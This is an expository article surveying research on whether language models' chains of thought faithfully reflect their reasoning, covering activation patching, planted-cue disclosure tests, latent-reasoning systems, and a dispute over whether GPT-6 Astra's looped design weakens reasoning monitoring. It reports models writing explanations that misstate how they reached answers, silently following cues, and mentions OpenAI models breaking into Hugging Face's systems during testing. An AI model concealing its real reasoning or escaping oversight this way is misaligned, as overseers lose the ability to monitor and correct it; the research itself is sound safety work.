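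*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested five small models on questions with two options, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. On most tasks, a probe could predict the final answer well from the model's activations at the last token before the chain of thought. The probe did worse on logical deduction, the task on which writing steps generally helped most. The researchers then took the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers and added a multiple of it to the model's activations while it wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction.

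If the text reported the answer inside the model, it should have changed to match the new answer, and sometimes it did. One model defended its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

However, the researchers kept altering the activations throughout the chain, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's state before the first word had already determined the answer. The models could also abandon an early answer. When *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* replaced the chain with a misleading one, every model changed more than half of its answers on an anachronism-spotting task, even though writing steps helped most of them little on that task.

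### Patching the written reasoning

A more direct test is whether the answer depends on the activations at the written tokens. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, ran models on the same question with and without a chain of thought. They copied activations from the run without a chain into the positions of the written reasoning, one layer at a time, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they patched the same number of other positions. If the two drops are $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$, the score for a layer is

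$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}}-\Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}}+\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}},$$

with an adjustment for very small drops. Drops of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give a score of 0.5.

The eleven models' scores, averaged over layers, ranged from 0 to 0.123. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was specially trained in reasoning, scored 0.082, while phi-4, nearly four times its size, scored 0.0065. Scores were close to zero on questions about common misconceptions. On GSM8K, they tended to be higher when a problem required more calculation.

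A low score doesn't prove that a model ignored its text. In the early layers, attention can move information from the written tokens to later positions, and patching the written tokens in a later layer then has no effect. Averaging over layers also hides a strong effect that occurs in only a few of them. The study's main comparisons use only 20 questions, and it lists identical figures for two models, which looks like a mistake. The difference between the two Phi models suggests that training in reasoning makes a model depend more on what it writes, but the two models may differ in other ways too.

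Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, intervened on concepts instead of token positions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's activations into many components, each ideally representing one concept. They identified the components that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought. Then they removed these shared components from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

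Across five models, removing the shared components lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared ones. The effect was usually largest in the middle to late layers. Overlap between the two runs poorly predicted the size of the effect. When overlap was above the median, the effect was above its own median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some components that affected the answer represented concepts the model never mentioned in its reasoning.

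Wang and colleagues treat a large effect as evidence that the chain of thought is faithful, but their intervention doesn't change the chain. A model that chose its answer first and then wrote a justification that had no effect on it could use the same concepts in both runs and get a high score. They also excluded questions on which writing a chain changed the model's answer.

### How models add in a single pass

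Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. They built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million features, which are components much like those of a sparse autoencoder. They then mapped how the active features influenced one another. The model used two parallel routes:

- One route estimated the size of the sum. A number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives about 92.
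- The other worked out the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Combining the two gives 95. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the tracing found no sign of it. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations, but developed a different way to add during training. Like the neighbour who remembered 408, it described a correct calculation that it hadn't used to get the answer. The model gave this explanation after answering, though, so this case doesn't show that a chain of thought written before an answer has no effect on it.

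An intervention supports the route for the last digit. The same feature is active when the model adds 36 to 1959 to fill in the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998 instead of 1995. But their map is incomplete, and they say the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

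The same method showed a case in which the model worked backwards from the user's suggested answer to an intermediate step. The model had to calculate a cosine that it couldn't work out, then multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. Suppressing the features for 4 or for dividing by 5 made it less likely to write 0.8. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root, and a wrong suggestion from the user didn't change the result.

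Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, also adds by parallel routes, according to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. It represents a number by its position on several circles, each of which records the remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. To add 6 and 8, it adds the remainders separately:

$$0+0=0 \pmod 2,\qquad 1+3=4 \pmod 5,\qquad 6+8=14\equiv 4 \pmod{10}.$$

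These smaller circles, together with larger ones such as the one for 100, give 14. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the paper behind Goodfire's article, shows that the model uses the same mechanism for months. It turns "six months after August" into 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The researchers could make the model name a different month by moving the sum along the circles, but they had to make the signal many times stronger than normal.

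Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carried 1 directly in versions of Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of its training. Dalton could read the carries from the activations using probes, and then patched activations between pairs of problems chosen so that changing a carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. In the main test, with 64 pairs, patching never produced the predicted answer. The model may not use the carries that the probes found, or Dalton may have patched the wrong places.

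When Dalton blocked the model's attention to lines about carrying, its predictions for later text changed. After reinforcement learning, they changed more than when Dalton blocked random lines. So a model may use carrying as a step when it writes out a sum, even if it adds differently in a single pass. Reinforcement learning also made the written solutions more useful. All three versions of the model that Dalton compared answered correctly more often after reading solutions from the final version than after reading those from the earlier two.

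## Tests of whether the written reasoning mentions what caused the answer

Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations and showed that it misdescribed how it did addition. An easier method works on any model whose reasoning text researchers can read. They add something to the question that influences the answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

### Planting a cue

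Suppose a model picks B on a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask the question again, adding the cue that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now picks C, the cue presumably changed its answer. Another model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the cue. The disclosure rate is the share of these changed answers whose chain of thought is judged to acknowledge the cue.

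Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and cues that always pointed to a wrong option. Five kinds of written cue make 12 × 498 × 5 = 29,880 runs. The answer moved to the cued option in 10,276 of them, and the chain acknowledged the cue in 7,161 of those:

$$\frac{7{,}161}{10{,}276} = 69.7\%.$$

The other 3,115 answers changed, but the written reasoning didn't acknowledge what influenced them. The count leaves out runs in which the answer stayed the same, because there was no influence to disclose.

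Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged the options in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. In their chains of thought, the models argued for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

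Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of cue on reasoning models in 2025. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that didn't acknowledge the cue tended to be longer than those that did, so the models hadn't left it out for lack of space. Further reinforcement learning raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

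Young's figure for R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice as high. Young's cues were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the two studies judged the text differently. The judging method alone can change the rate a lot, so no single percentage describes how often reasoning models disclose a cue. For the professor cue, a procedure that began with a keyword search gave a disclosure rate of 97.3%, while judging whether the reasoning depended on the cue gave 53.9%. So the models nearly always wrote something about the professor, but often attributed the answer to other considerations.

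Comparisons within one study are safer. Young used the same judge throughout, and the rate at which models mentioned the cue ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of the difference. Across types of cue, the rate was lowest (35.5%) for a claim that the model had chosen the option itself in an earlier conversation, and highest (79.4%) for a claim that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key.

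### Cues in emails and browsing history

In ordinary use, an assistant is more likely to see its user's opinions than a professor's endorsement of a multiple-choice answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used such opinions as cues for 15 models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The model was either given a plain summary of the user's politics or had to infer them from raw material such as emails. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool.

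Gema and colleagues counted a chain of thought as disclosing only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models disclosed less often when they had to infer the user's preference than when it was stated, and less often when it came from a tool than from a message. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap.

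These rates are harder to interpret than Young's. Each question had two sides, and between 43% and 58% of the answers took the user's side, depending on how the cue arrived. Some of those answers would probably have done so without the cue. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model took neither side when it saw no cue, but that doesn't show which side it would have taken if it had to choose. When a model agrees with the user by coincidence, there is no influence for its reasoning to mention. If tool outputs influence models less than messages do, such coincidences would also explain part of the gap.

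### Opposite questions, same answer

Chains of thought might be more reliable when nobody plants a cue to mislead the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of them, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, although the correct answer is yes. In one of those, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

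Arcuschin and colleagues put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, with ten attempts at each question. They flagged a pair if three conditions held:

- The model did much better on one question than on the other, by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards yes or towards no.
- The question it did worse on was the one where this leaning gave the wrong answer.

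The study flagged apparent contradictions in 13.49% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. An earlier version reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. The rates fell when the researchers removed ambiguous questions, so some of the apparent contradictions had been reasonable answers to unclear questions.

They interpret the remaining cases as a hidden leaning towards yes or no, which the model then justifies. They also consider another explanation, that the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls. If a model recalls one release date for a film in the first question and another in the second, its written reasoning may honestly reflect how it reached each answer. This explanation remains possible for the 52% of flagged pairs in the typical model where the facts changed but the argument didn't. It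 can't explain the 18% where the model used the same facts but argued differently.

The same study found gaps of another kind in competition mathematics. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ the equation

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for $n = 1$ and tried one combination for $n = 2$, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every larger $n$, and gave the correct answer, $n = 1$. No such examination appears in the text. The model may have guessed, or it may have recognized the problem, but the argument it wrote can't have established the answer.

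### Cues that take work to use

A model can use a cue such as "the answer is C" without writing anything, so the cue may not appear in its written reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested cues that take work to use. It chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple choice, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. A model that got the right answer when given the cue must have used it.

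One of the 131 clues was a programmer's note giving the expected answer as the length of a line of placeholder text plus 4,002. The line has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. METR tested each model on the clues alone, without letting it write steps, and counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the right answer no more than about 1% of the time.

METR examined 21,272 runs with clues of this kind and found only three in which the chain plausibly neither showed the work nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the earlier studies, because a model that wrote "in a dream I saw I was supposed to multiply 8 and 2" and then did the calculation would pass, although it misreported where the calculation came from. When METR required the chain to mention the clue, the models often failed, even on difficult clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make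 the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them. The prompt may also have made the models write about the clues more.

Given how METR selected the clues, some trace of the work had to be in the text, as Korbak and colleagues' argument about serial reasoning predicts. The experiment shows that the work was also almost always readable, which the selection did not guarantee.

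Newer models show a similar pattern. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models on 60 hard science questions with cues pointing to wrong options. Some cues stated the option. Others required a calculation. For example, if letters are numbered from A as 0, X and D are 23 and 3, and their sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which points to option C.

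With the simple cues, every model silently chose the cued option more often than it chose that option without a cue. The increase was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. With the calculated cues, the increase was never more than 5 points, and models that followed the cue generally wrote out the calculation. Dhoot and Hao point out that the models may have been unable to decode these cues silently or merely less inclined to follow them. In a further test with several kinds of puzzle, models often wrote out the decoding even when they could do it silently, a habit that different training could change.

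An informal experiment posted on a forum in July 2026 varied the type of question instead of the cue. Three small models saw a wrong answer that the user claimed to have worked out or to believe. On school arithmetic, where the models needed written steps, the suggestion changed at most 2.2% of their answers. On questions about general knowledge and common sense, where they mostly didn't need them, it changed between 4% and 41%. The most easily swayed model, Gemma 3 4B, mentioned the user's suggestion in one of 489 such cases.

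This was one person's five-week project, with one kind of cue and no model larger than about eight billion parameters, so it justifies a larger experiment more than it supports a general conclusion about language models. It also doesn't establish why the models resisted the cue on arithmetic questions. They may have resisted it because they could check a suggested sum by doing the arithmetic, which they couldn't do for a suggested fact, rather than because they needed to write out their reasoning. The cue changed only 13 arithmetic answers, too few to show whether models mention a cue more often when they need written reasoning to reach the answer.

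### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues use the results of Turpin, Chen, Arcuschin and others to argue that a chain of thought isn't an explanation of the answer.

1. An explanation must disclose what caused the answer, and the answer must depend on the steps it gives.
2. Chains of thought often omit a cause, or contain steps that made no difference.
3. A chain with these faults can be as convincing as one without them.
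4. So a chain of thought isn't enough to explain an answer unless someone checks it by other means.

For premise 2, Barez and colleagues also cite cases in which a model makes a mistake and later corrects it without comment. For example, it may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then add 13, the correct length, in a later step. The 13 can't have come from the earlier line. Premise 3 matters because people rely on chains of thought. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought present them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

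The conclusion is well supported, but it is narrower than the slogan "chain of thought is not explainability". Barez and colleagues allow that a chain can give enough insight for a particular purpose without matching every internal computation. In METR's experiment, a second model read the first model's reasoning without seeing the clue and judged whether the first model had used one. It detected 99% of the cases where a clue was used, even when the clues were so easy that the first model could use them without writing out any reasoning. It wrongly reported a clue in about 4% of solutions reached without one. A reader can therefore tell from the text that something other than the stated reasoning produced the answer, even when the text doesn't mention what it was.

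Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that omits a cue may be incomplete without being false. They tested three small models and found that when a cue changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention it. They then replaced these chains with three dots. In many combinations of model, questions and cue, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one combination 60% did. An unfamiliar row of dots can disturb a model in other ways, but the result suggests that at least some of the chains had affected the answers.

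Their other evidence for incompleteness is weaker. When Gemma 3 4B had 16 attempts at each question with the professor cue, the chance that at least one chain mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But a model that mentions the cue in only 13% of independent attempts would reach 89%, and would still omit it in the rest. Extra attempts made almost no difference when the cues were in metadata or marked by black squares.

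Zaman and Srivastava also report that a cue can affect the answer partly through a chain of thought that never mentions it. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for C, and those arguments might then lead it to choose C. The chain would omit the cue, but its steps would still help cause the answer. The omission therefore doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning had no effect, or that the model could have answered without that reasoning.

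Mentioning a cue also doesn't show that the writing was necessary. A model that writes "the professor says C, so I'll choose C" has disclosed what influenced its choice, but it could have chosen C without writing anything. METR tested models on three of the cues from Anthropic's tests: a professor's opinion, an answer in metadata and a piece of grading code. Without any written reasoning, every model could identify the answer a cue pointed to at least 99% of the time.

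## Systems built to reason without writing

A model may need to write a chain of thought to reach its answer even if the chain omits a cue that influenced it. One way to test whether a task needs written steps is to build a system that doesn't write them. In what researchers call latent reasoning, the system works through several steps in its activations and writes only the answer. If it does as well as a system that writes its steps, the task doesn't require written steps, though it may still require unwritten ones.

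### Taking the steps away during training

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained a model to multiply in writing and then removed the written steps one token at a time. One of their examples is 12 × 34, which also happens to be 408. The model writes 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 and adds them. It writes every number backwards, because carrying is easier when the units come first. The text it learns to produce shrinks like this:

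> Stage 0: 84 + 063, answer 804
>
> Stage 1: 4 + 063, answer 804
>
> Stage 3: 063, answer 804
>
> Stage 6: answer 804

The written steps have to be removed gradually. Accuracy fell when Deng and colleagues removed tokens twice as fast, or started from the end of the steps instead of the beginning.

After training that included written steps, GPT-2 Small, an old model with 117 million parameters, could multiply pairs of nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. With written steps it was 100% accurate but took eleven times as long. When trained only on questions and answers, the same model got no nine-digit problems right and only 29% of four-digit ones. So a model of this size needed written steps to learn long multiplication, but could then multiply without them.

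Multiplication is a favourable case because much of the work can happen in parallel and the model still ran a forward pass for each digit of the answer. With eleven-digit numbers, it could no longer drop every step, though it got over 70% right when it kept some. The loss was larger on the word problems in GSM8K. Mistral 7B scored 51% after its steps were gradually removed, compared with 68% with written steps and 38% when trained without any. Phi-3, which is about half that size, scored 31%, 74% and 28% in the same three conditions, so removing the steps gradually hardly helped it.

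Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that the method can work for a task called parity. The model sees a string of zeros and ones and has to say whether certain places in it contain an odd number of ones, without being told which places count. Theorists had already proved that the usual training methods can't learn this from a reasonable number of examples if they see only questions and answers. Written steps make it learnable by combining the places in pairs, then combining the results in the same way. For 16 places, the model writes eight results, then four, then two, then the answer.

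Training starts with all of these results in the text, then blanks out the eight results, then the four, then the two. At each stage, the activations have to supply the missing results, and one more layer learns to combine them. A task with $k$ places therefore takes $\log_2 k$ stages and as many layers. In an experiment with 16 places hidden among 30, a four-layer model reached 100% accuracy without any written results. Each of its layers attended to the same pairs that the written steps had combined, and the intermediate results were now in the layers instead of the text.

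The proof covers a highly simplified transformer. Huang and colleagues decide in advance which layer handles which round, restrict what each position can attend to, and leave blank tokens where the steps used to be. An ordinary chain of thought lacks this structure, so the theorem doesn't explain why Mistral kept some of its ability and Phi-3 kept almost none.

### Feeding activations back in place of a word

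Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, leave out the token that normally links one forward pass to the next. Their method, Coconut, passes the last layer's activations straight back to the first layer. If $h_t$ is the list of numbers from the last layer at position $t$, and $e(y)$ is the list that stands for token $y$, the next input is

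$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} e(y_{t+1}) & \text{when the model writes,} \\ h_t & \text{when it doesn't.} \end{cases}$$

Each such "continuous thought" adds another pass through all the model's layers, so the model can do more operations in a row, just as it can with written steps. The model also doesn't have to settle on one word, because a list of numbers can in principle represent several possible next steps at once.

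Coconut also learns from written reasoning. Training begins with full chains of thought, and each later stage replaces one more written step with one or two continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they created. Each ProsQA puzzle contains many statements such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model has to chain the relevant ones together to determine which of two categories a named individual belongs to. The table compares the method with several controls.

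| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Questions and answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, blank tokens instead of activations | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Activations, but no gradual stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beats written reasoning by nearly 20 points. The gain must come mainly from the gradual training, whatever the continuous thoughts contain, because a model trained the same way with blank tokens did just as well, and one with nothing in place of the steps did almost as well. Hao and colleagues instead attribute the gain to a search that follows several routes at once. When they made the model write after one continuous thought, it spread its probability over several categories, with "lempus" highest at 0.33. After two, it put 0.87 on "rorpus",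 which isn't on the route through "lempus". These probabilities do look like a search over several routes.

On GSM8K, however, continuous thoughts scored ten points higher than blank tokens in the same positions, with the same stages of training. Blank tokens add only parallel computation, like the filler tokens in earlier experiments, so this gap is good evidence that passing the activations back helps. Written steps still scored almost nine points higher than continuous thoughts.

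The last row shows that Coconut depends on words during training. Without them, it did no better than a model trained without any reasoning steps. A related method, CODI, also depends on words during training. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), CODI trains a model to match, at certain steps, the activations of another model that reasons in writing.

### Running the same layers again

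A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, repeats some of its layers within a single forward pass. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters. It has three parts:

1. Two layers turn the text into activations.
2. Four layers take these activations together with a working state, which starts out as random numbers, and produce a new state. The model runs these four layers $r$ times. They receive the original activations again on every loop, which keeps the process stable.
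3. Two more layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

The number of layers that the computation passes through is

$$2 + 4r + 2.$$

With one loop, the model's effective depth is 8 layers, the number it actually has. With 32 loops, its effective depth is 132 layers, more than twice the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose it later. Unlike Coconut, the model learned to use the extra loops from ordinary text, without needing examples of written reasoning.

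More loops improved its answers, but not equally on every task. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, the model's scores on completing everyday descriptions levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on mathematics and programming kept improving. He also describes experiments in which looping made models better at multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how much they could memorize. We would expect this if the loops carry out steps and don't just give the model more capacity.

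A looped model does more computation before each token and can still write a chain of thought, so recurrent depth doesn't by itself replace writing. The theorems about a single forward pass still apply to a model with any fixed number of loops, because its depth is also fixed.

Looping saves parameters but takes time. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop is a full pass through the repeated layers, and that in standard implementations the stored activations take up more memory with every loop.

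### A small system that solves puzzles without text

BDH-CQ, from the company Pathway, also repeats a computation, but it isn't a transformer. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. BDH-CQ reads the examples one by one and updates a memory $S$. It then loads the new grid into a workspace $H$ and revises it repeatedly,

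$$H_{r+1} = F(H_r, S),$$

before it produces the finished grid. It writes nothing in between.

With 150 million parameters and two attempts at each puzzle, it solved 118 of 400 (29.5%) at $0.0007 per puzzle. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI reasoning model, scored 34.2% at its low setting for about eleven times the price. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, said in a statement that he had replicated the result. The article also notes that many other models score far higher.

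The first few rounds of revision seem to help, but further ones may add little. Engdahl and colleagues trained a version that can run at three levels of effort, and it solved 21%, 27% and 29.5% of the puzzles as the effort rose. In a separate comparison of two settings of the finished system, the higher setting solved only seven more puzzles, a difference that could be due to chance.

The system's failures suggest that it has trouble with longer procedures. In one test, it had to arrange coloured bars by height after being given examples with two to four bars. It was almost always right with five bars, but with eight it got only 1 of 24 right. In a follow-up, adding one example with eight bars raised its score on eight-bar inputs from 0 to 13 out of 24. Some of the failures therefore came from not extending the rule to longer rows, but the system still got nearly half of the inputs wrong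 when it had an example of that length.

BDH-CQ can solve some novel puzzles without writing any intermediate steps. No version of it writes them, so its results can't show how much worse it performs without them. Pathway also keeps the exact update rules secret, so outsiders can test the system's behavior but can't examine the mechanism behind it.

### Tokens that aren't words

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a method called Abstract Chain-of-Thought, which replaces the words in a language model's reasoning with 64 new tokens, labelled with letters. These tokens mean nothing at first, and the model has to learn to use them.

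1. It sees a question, a written chain of thought, a string of the new tokens and the answer. When it predicts the answer, it can't attend to the written reasoning. Anything useful in that text has to pass through the activations at the new tokens.
2. The written reasoning disappears, and the model learns to produce a string of new tokens from the question alone and then answer.
3. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards the strings that lead to good answers.

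On 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% with this method and produced 144 tokens per problem, including its response. With written reasoning and similar training, it scored 92.6% and produced 1,671. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 50.5% with this method and 51.5% with written reasoning.

On harder competition problems from 2025, they were 24.4% and 25.6%, but the saving here is less impressive than it looks because the model probably still did much of its reasoning in words. It produced 3,438 tokens per problem, of which at most 128 could be the new ones, so at least 3,300 were ordinary text in the response.

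The new tokens seem to carry information rather than just give the model room to compute, because their order matters. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled them before the model answered, accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 7.8 points. Cutting the string to 32 tokens lowered accuracy by 6 points. A model with identical pause tokens scored only 78.6%, but it hadn't gone through the same training, so this is a weaker control than the one for Coconut.

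Nobody knows what the tokens in Abstract Chain-of-Thought mean, though they still appear in the text, where researchers can count and rearrange them. They are in effect a private code, like using "Tuesday" for an order of the five cups, except that they don't look like English.

### Switching between activations and text

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) combines Coconut's feedback with ordinary writing. The models write text until they produce a marker that starts a silent stretch. A small added network then repeatedly converts the last layer's activations into the next input, until the closest match to the result is the marker that ends the stretch. The models return to text whenever they need a tool, since a search engine or a Python program can't take activations as input.

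On the same kind of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 84.6% and the best comparable model that reasoned only in text scored 82.8%, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. The hybrid was clearly better on GAIA, a test of research tasks that require tools (43.7% against 38.8%). It also took about half as many steps as a text-only model, though only 37% of its steps were silent and the rest were written.

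Zou and colleagues then interfered with the silent steps in several ways. The table gives accuracy on the competition problems.

| What happened to the silent steps | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Each replaced by the nearest word | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Shuffled within each stretch | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| All replaced by their average | 53.6% | 58.4% |
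| Replaced by steps from another problem | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| Not allowed, so the model wrote everything | 80.4% | 78.8% |

Replacing the silent steps with their average or with steps from another problem lowered accuracy by 30 to 40 points, so their content clearly affects the answer. But this doesn't mean that the models need them. A model that has to write everything does far better than one given silent steps from the wrong problem, just as a false written step can mislead a model that would have managed without any. The larger model lost nine points when it had to write everything, but a model of the same size trained only on text scored 87.4%. The loss therefore seems to come from how the hybrid was trained rather than from the problems themselves.

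In the nearest-words row, replacing each silent step with an ordinary word lowers the score by only one or two points, even though Zou and colleagues present their system as one that thinks "beyond human language". The drop is small because they trained the added network to reproduce the words of a written chain of thought. These models seem to do something close to silent writing. Their steps are therefore easier to inspect, but the results are weak evidence that the models reason in a way that words can't express.

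### What the words are worth

Giving up written words lowers scores by very different amounts, from 43 points for Phi-3 on GSM8K to about two for Abstract Chain-of-Thought and nothing measurable for the hybrid models. The newer systems lose less partly because they still write a response or most of their steps. None of these comparisons involves a model close in size to the leading ones, so the loss for those is unknown.

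The models seem to need intermediate states, but these don't seem to have to be words, at least for the kinds of problem these studies used. The parity model computed every pair in its layers, Coconut lost ten points on GSM8K when blank tokens replaced its activations, and the hybrid models failed about half the time when given another problem's states. All the systems described here except the recurrent-depth model and BDH-CQ were still trained on examples of written reasoning, and neither of those two has a controlled comparison with a version that writes.

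### The dispute about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. In the Fortune article *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) adds that only part of the model is looped.

OpenAI has said much less. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, doesn't discuss the architecture. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that he wanted to prevent a race "kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's present models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Gizmodo points out in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* that he didn't deny that Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping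 to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would confirm that Astra uses recurrent depth, but it is Kahn's paraphrase, not a quotation.

Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra is looped. He also notes that Pachocki's figure would fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Outsiders don't know which layers repeat, if any do, or how often. They also can't convert the factor of two into a layer count, because OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omits the number of layers in that model.

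Looping a whole model twice doubles its opaque serial depth. That increase is small compared with the one in the model that Geiping and colleagues built, which goes from 8 layers to 132, or with the hundredfold increase from feeding activations back a hundred times. If Pachocki's statement is accurate, Astra can do somewhat more computation between one token and the next than GPT-4 could, but it can't carry out a long chain of reasoning there.

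Several safety experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until models did all their reasoning in a form people can't read. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had just led an investigation into how OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing in July. He said the investigation would have been much harder without the models' chains of thought, and according to Gizmodo he called the reported change possibly "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

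OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But OpenAI thinks the model still struggles to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need, according to the Axios article *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Pachocki agrees that the trend is bad, and says its causes don't depend on changes in architecture. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to models becoming more intelligent. This is plausible, since Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that more capable models rely less on written steps for the same task.

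Outsiders can't check the explanation, because that would require comparing Astra with a version that differs only in its looping. A little evidence suggests that design can affect how much a model writes. Raschka describes an experiment in which a one-billion-parameter model received its own final activations along with each new token. It wrote shorter reasoning with no loss of accuracy, but the difference disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions.

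Pachocki's reply is more convincing about what Astra does now than about the precedent. A factor of two describes OpenAI's current models, but it doesn't commit the company or its competitors to staying within it. He told reporters that OpenAI would have to improve its monitoring, perhaps by reading activations as well as text, or by getting its models to write more.
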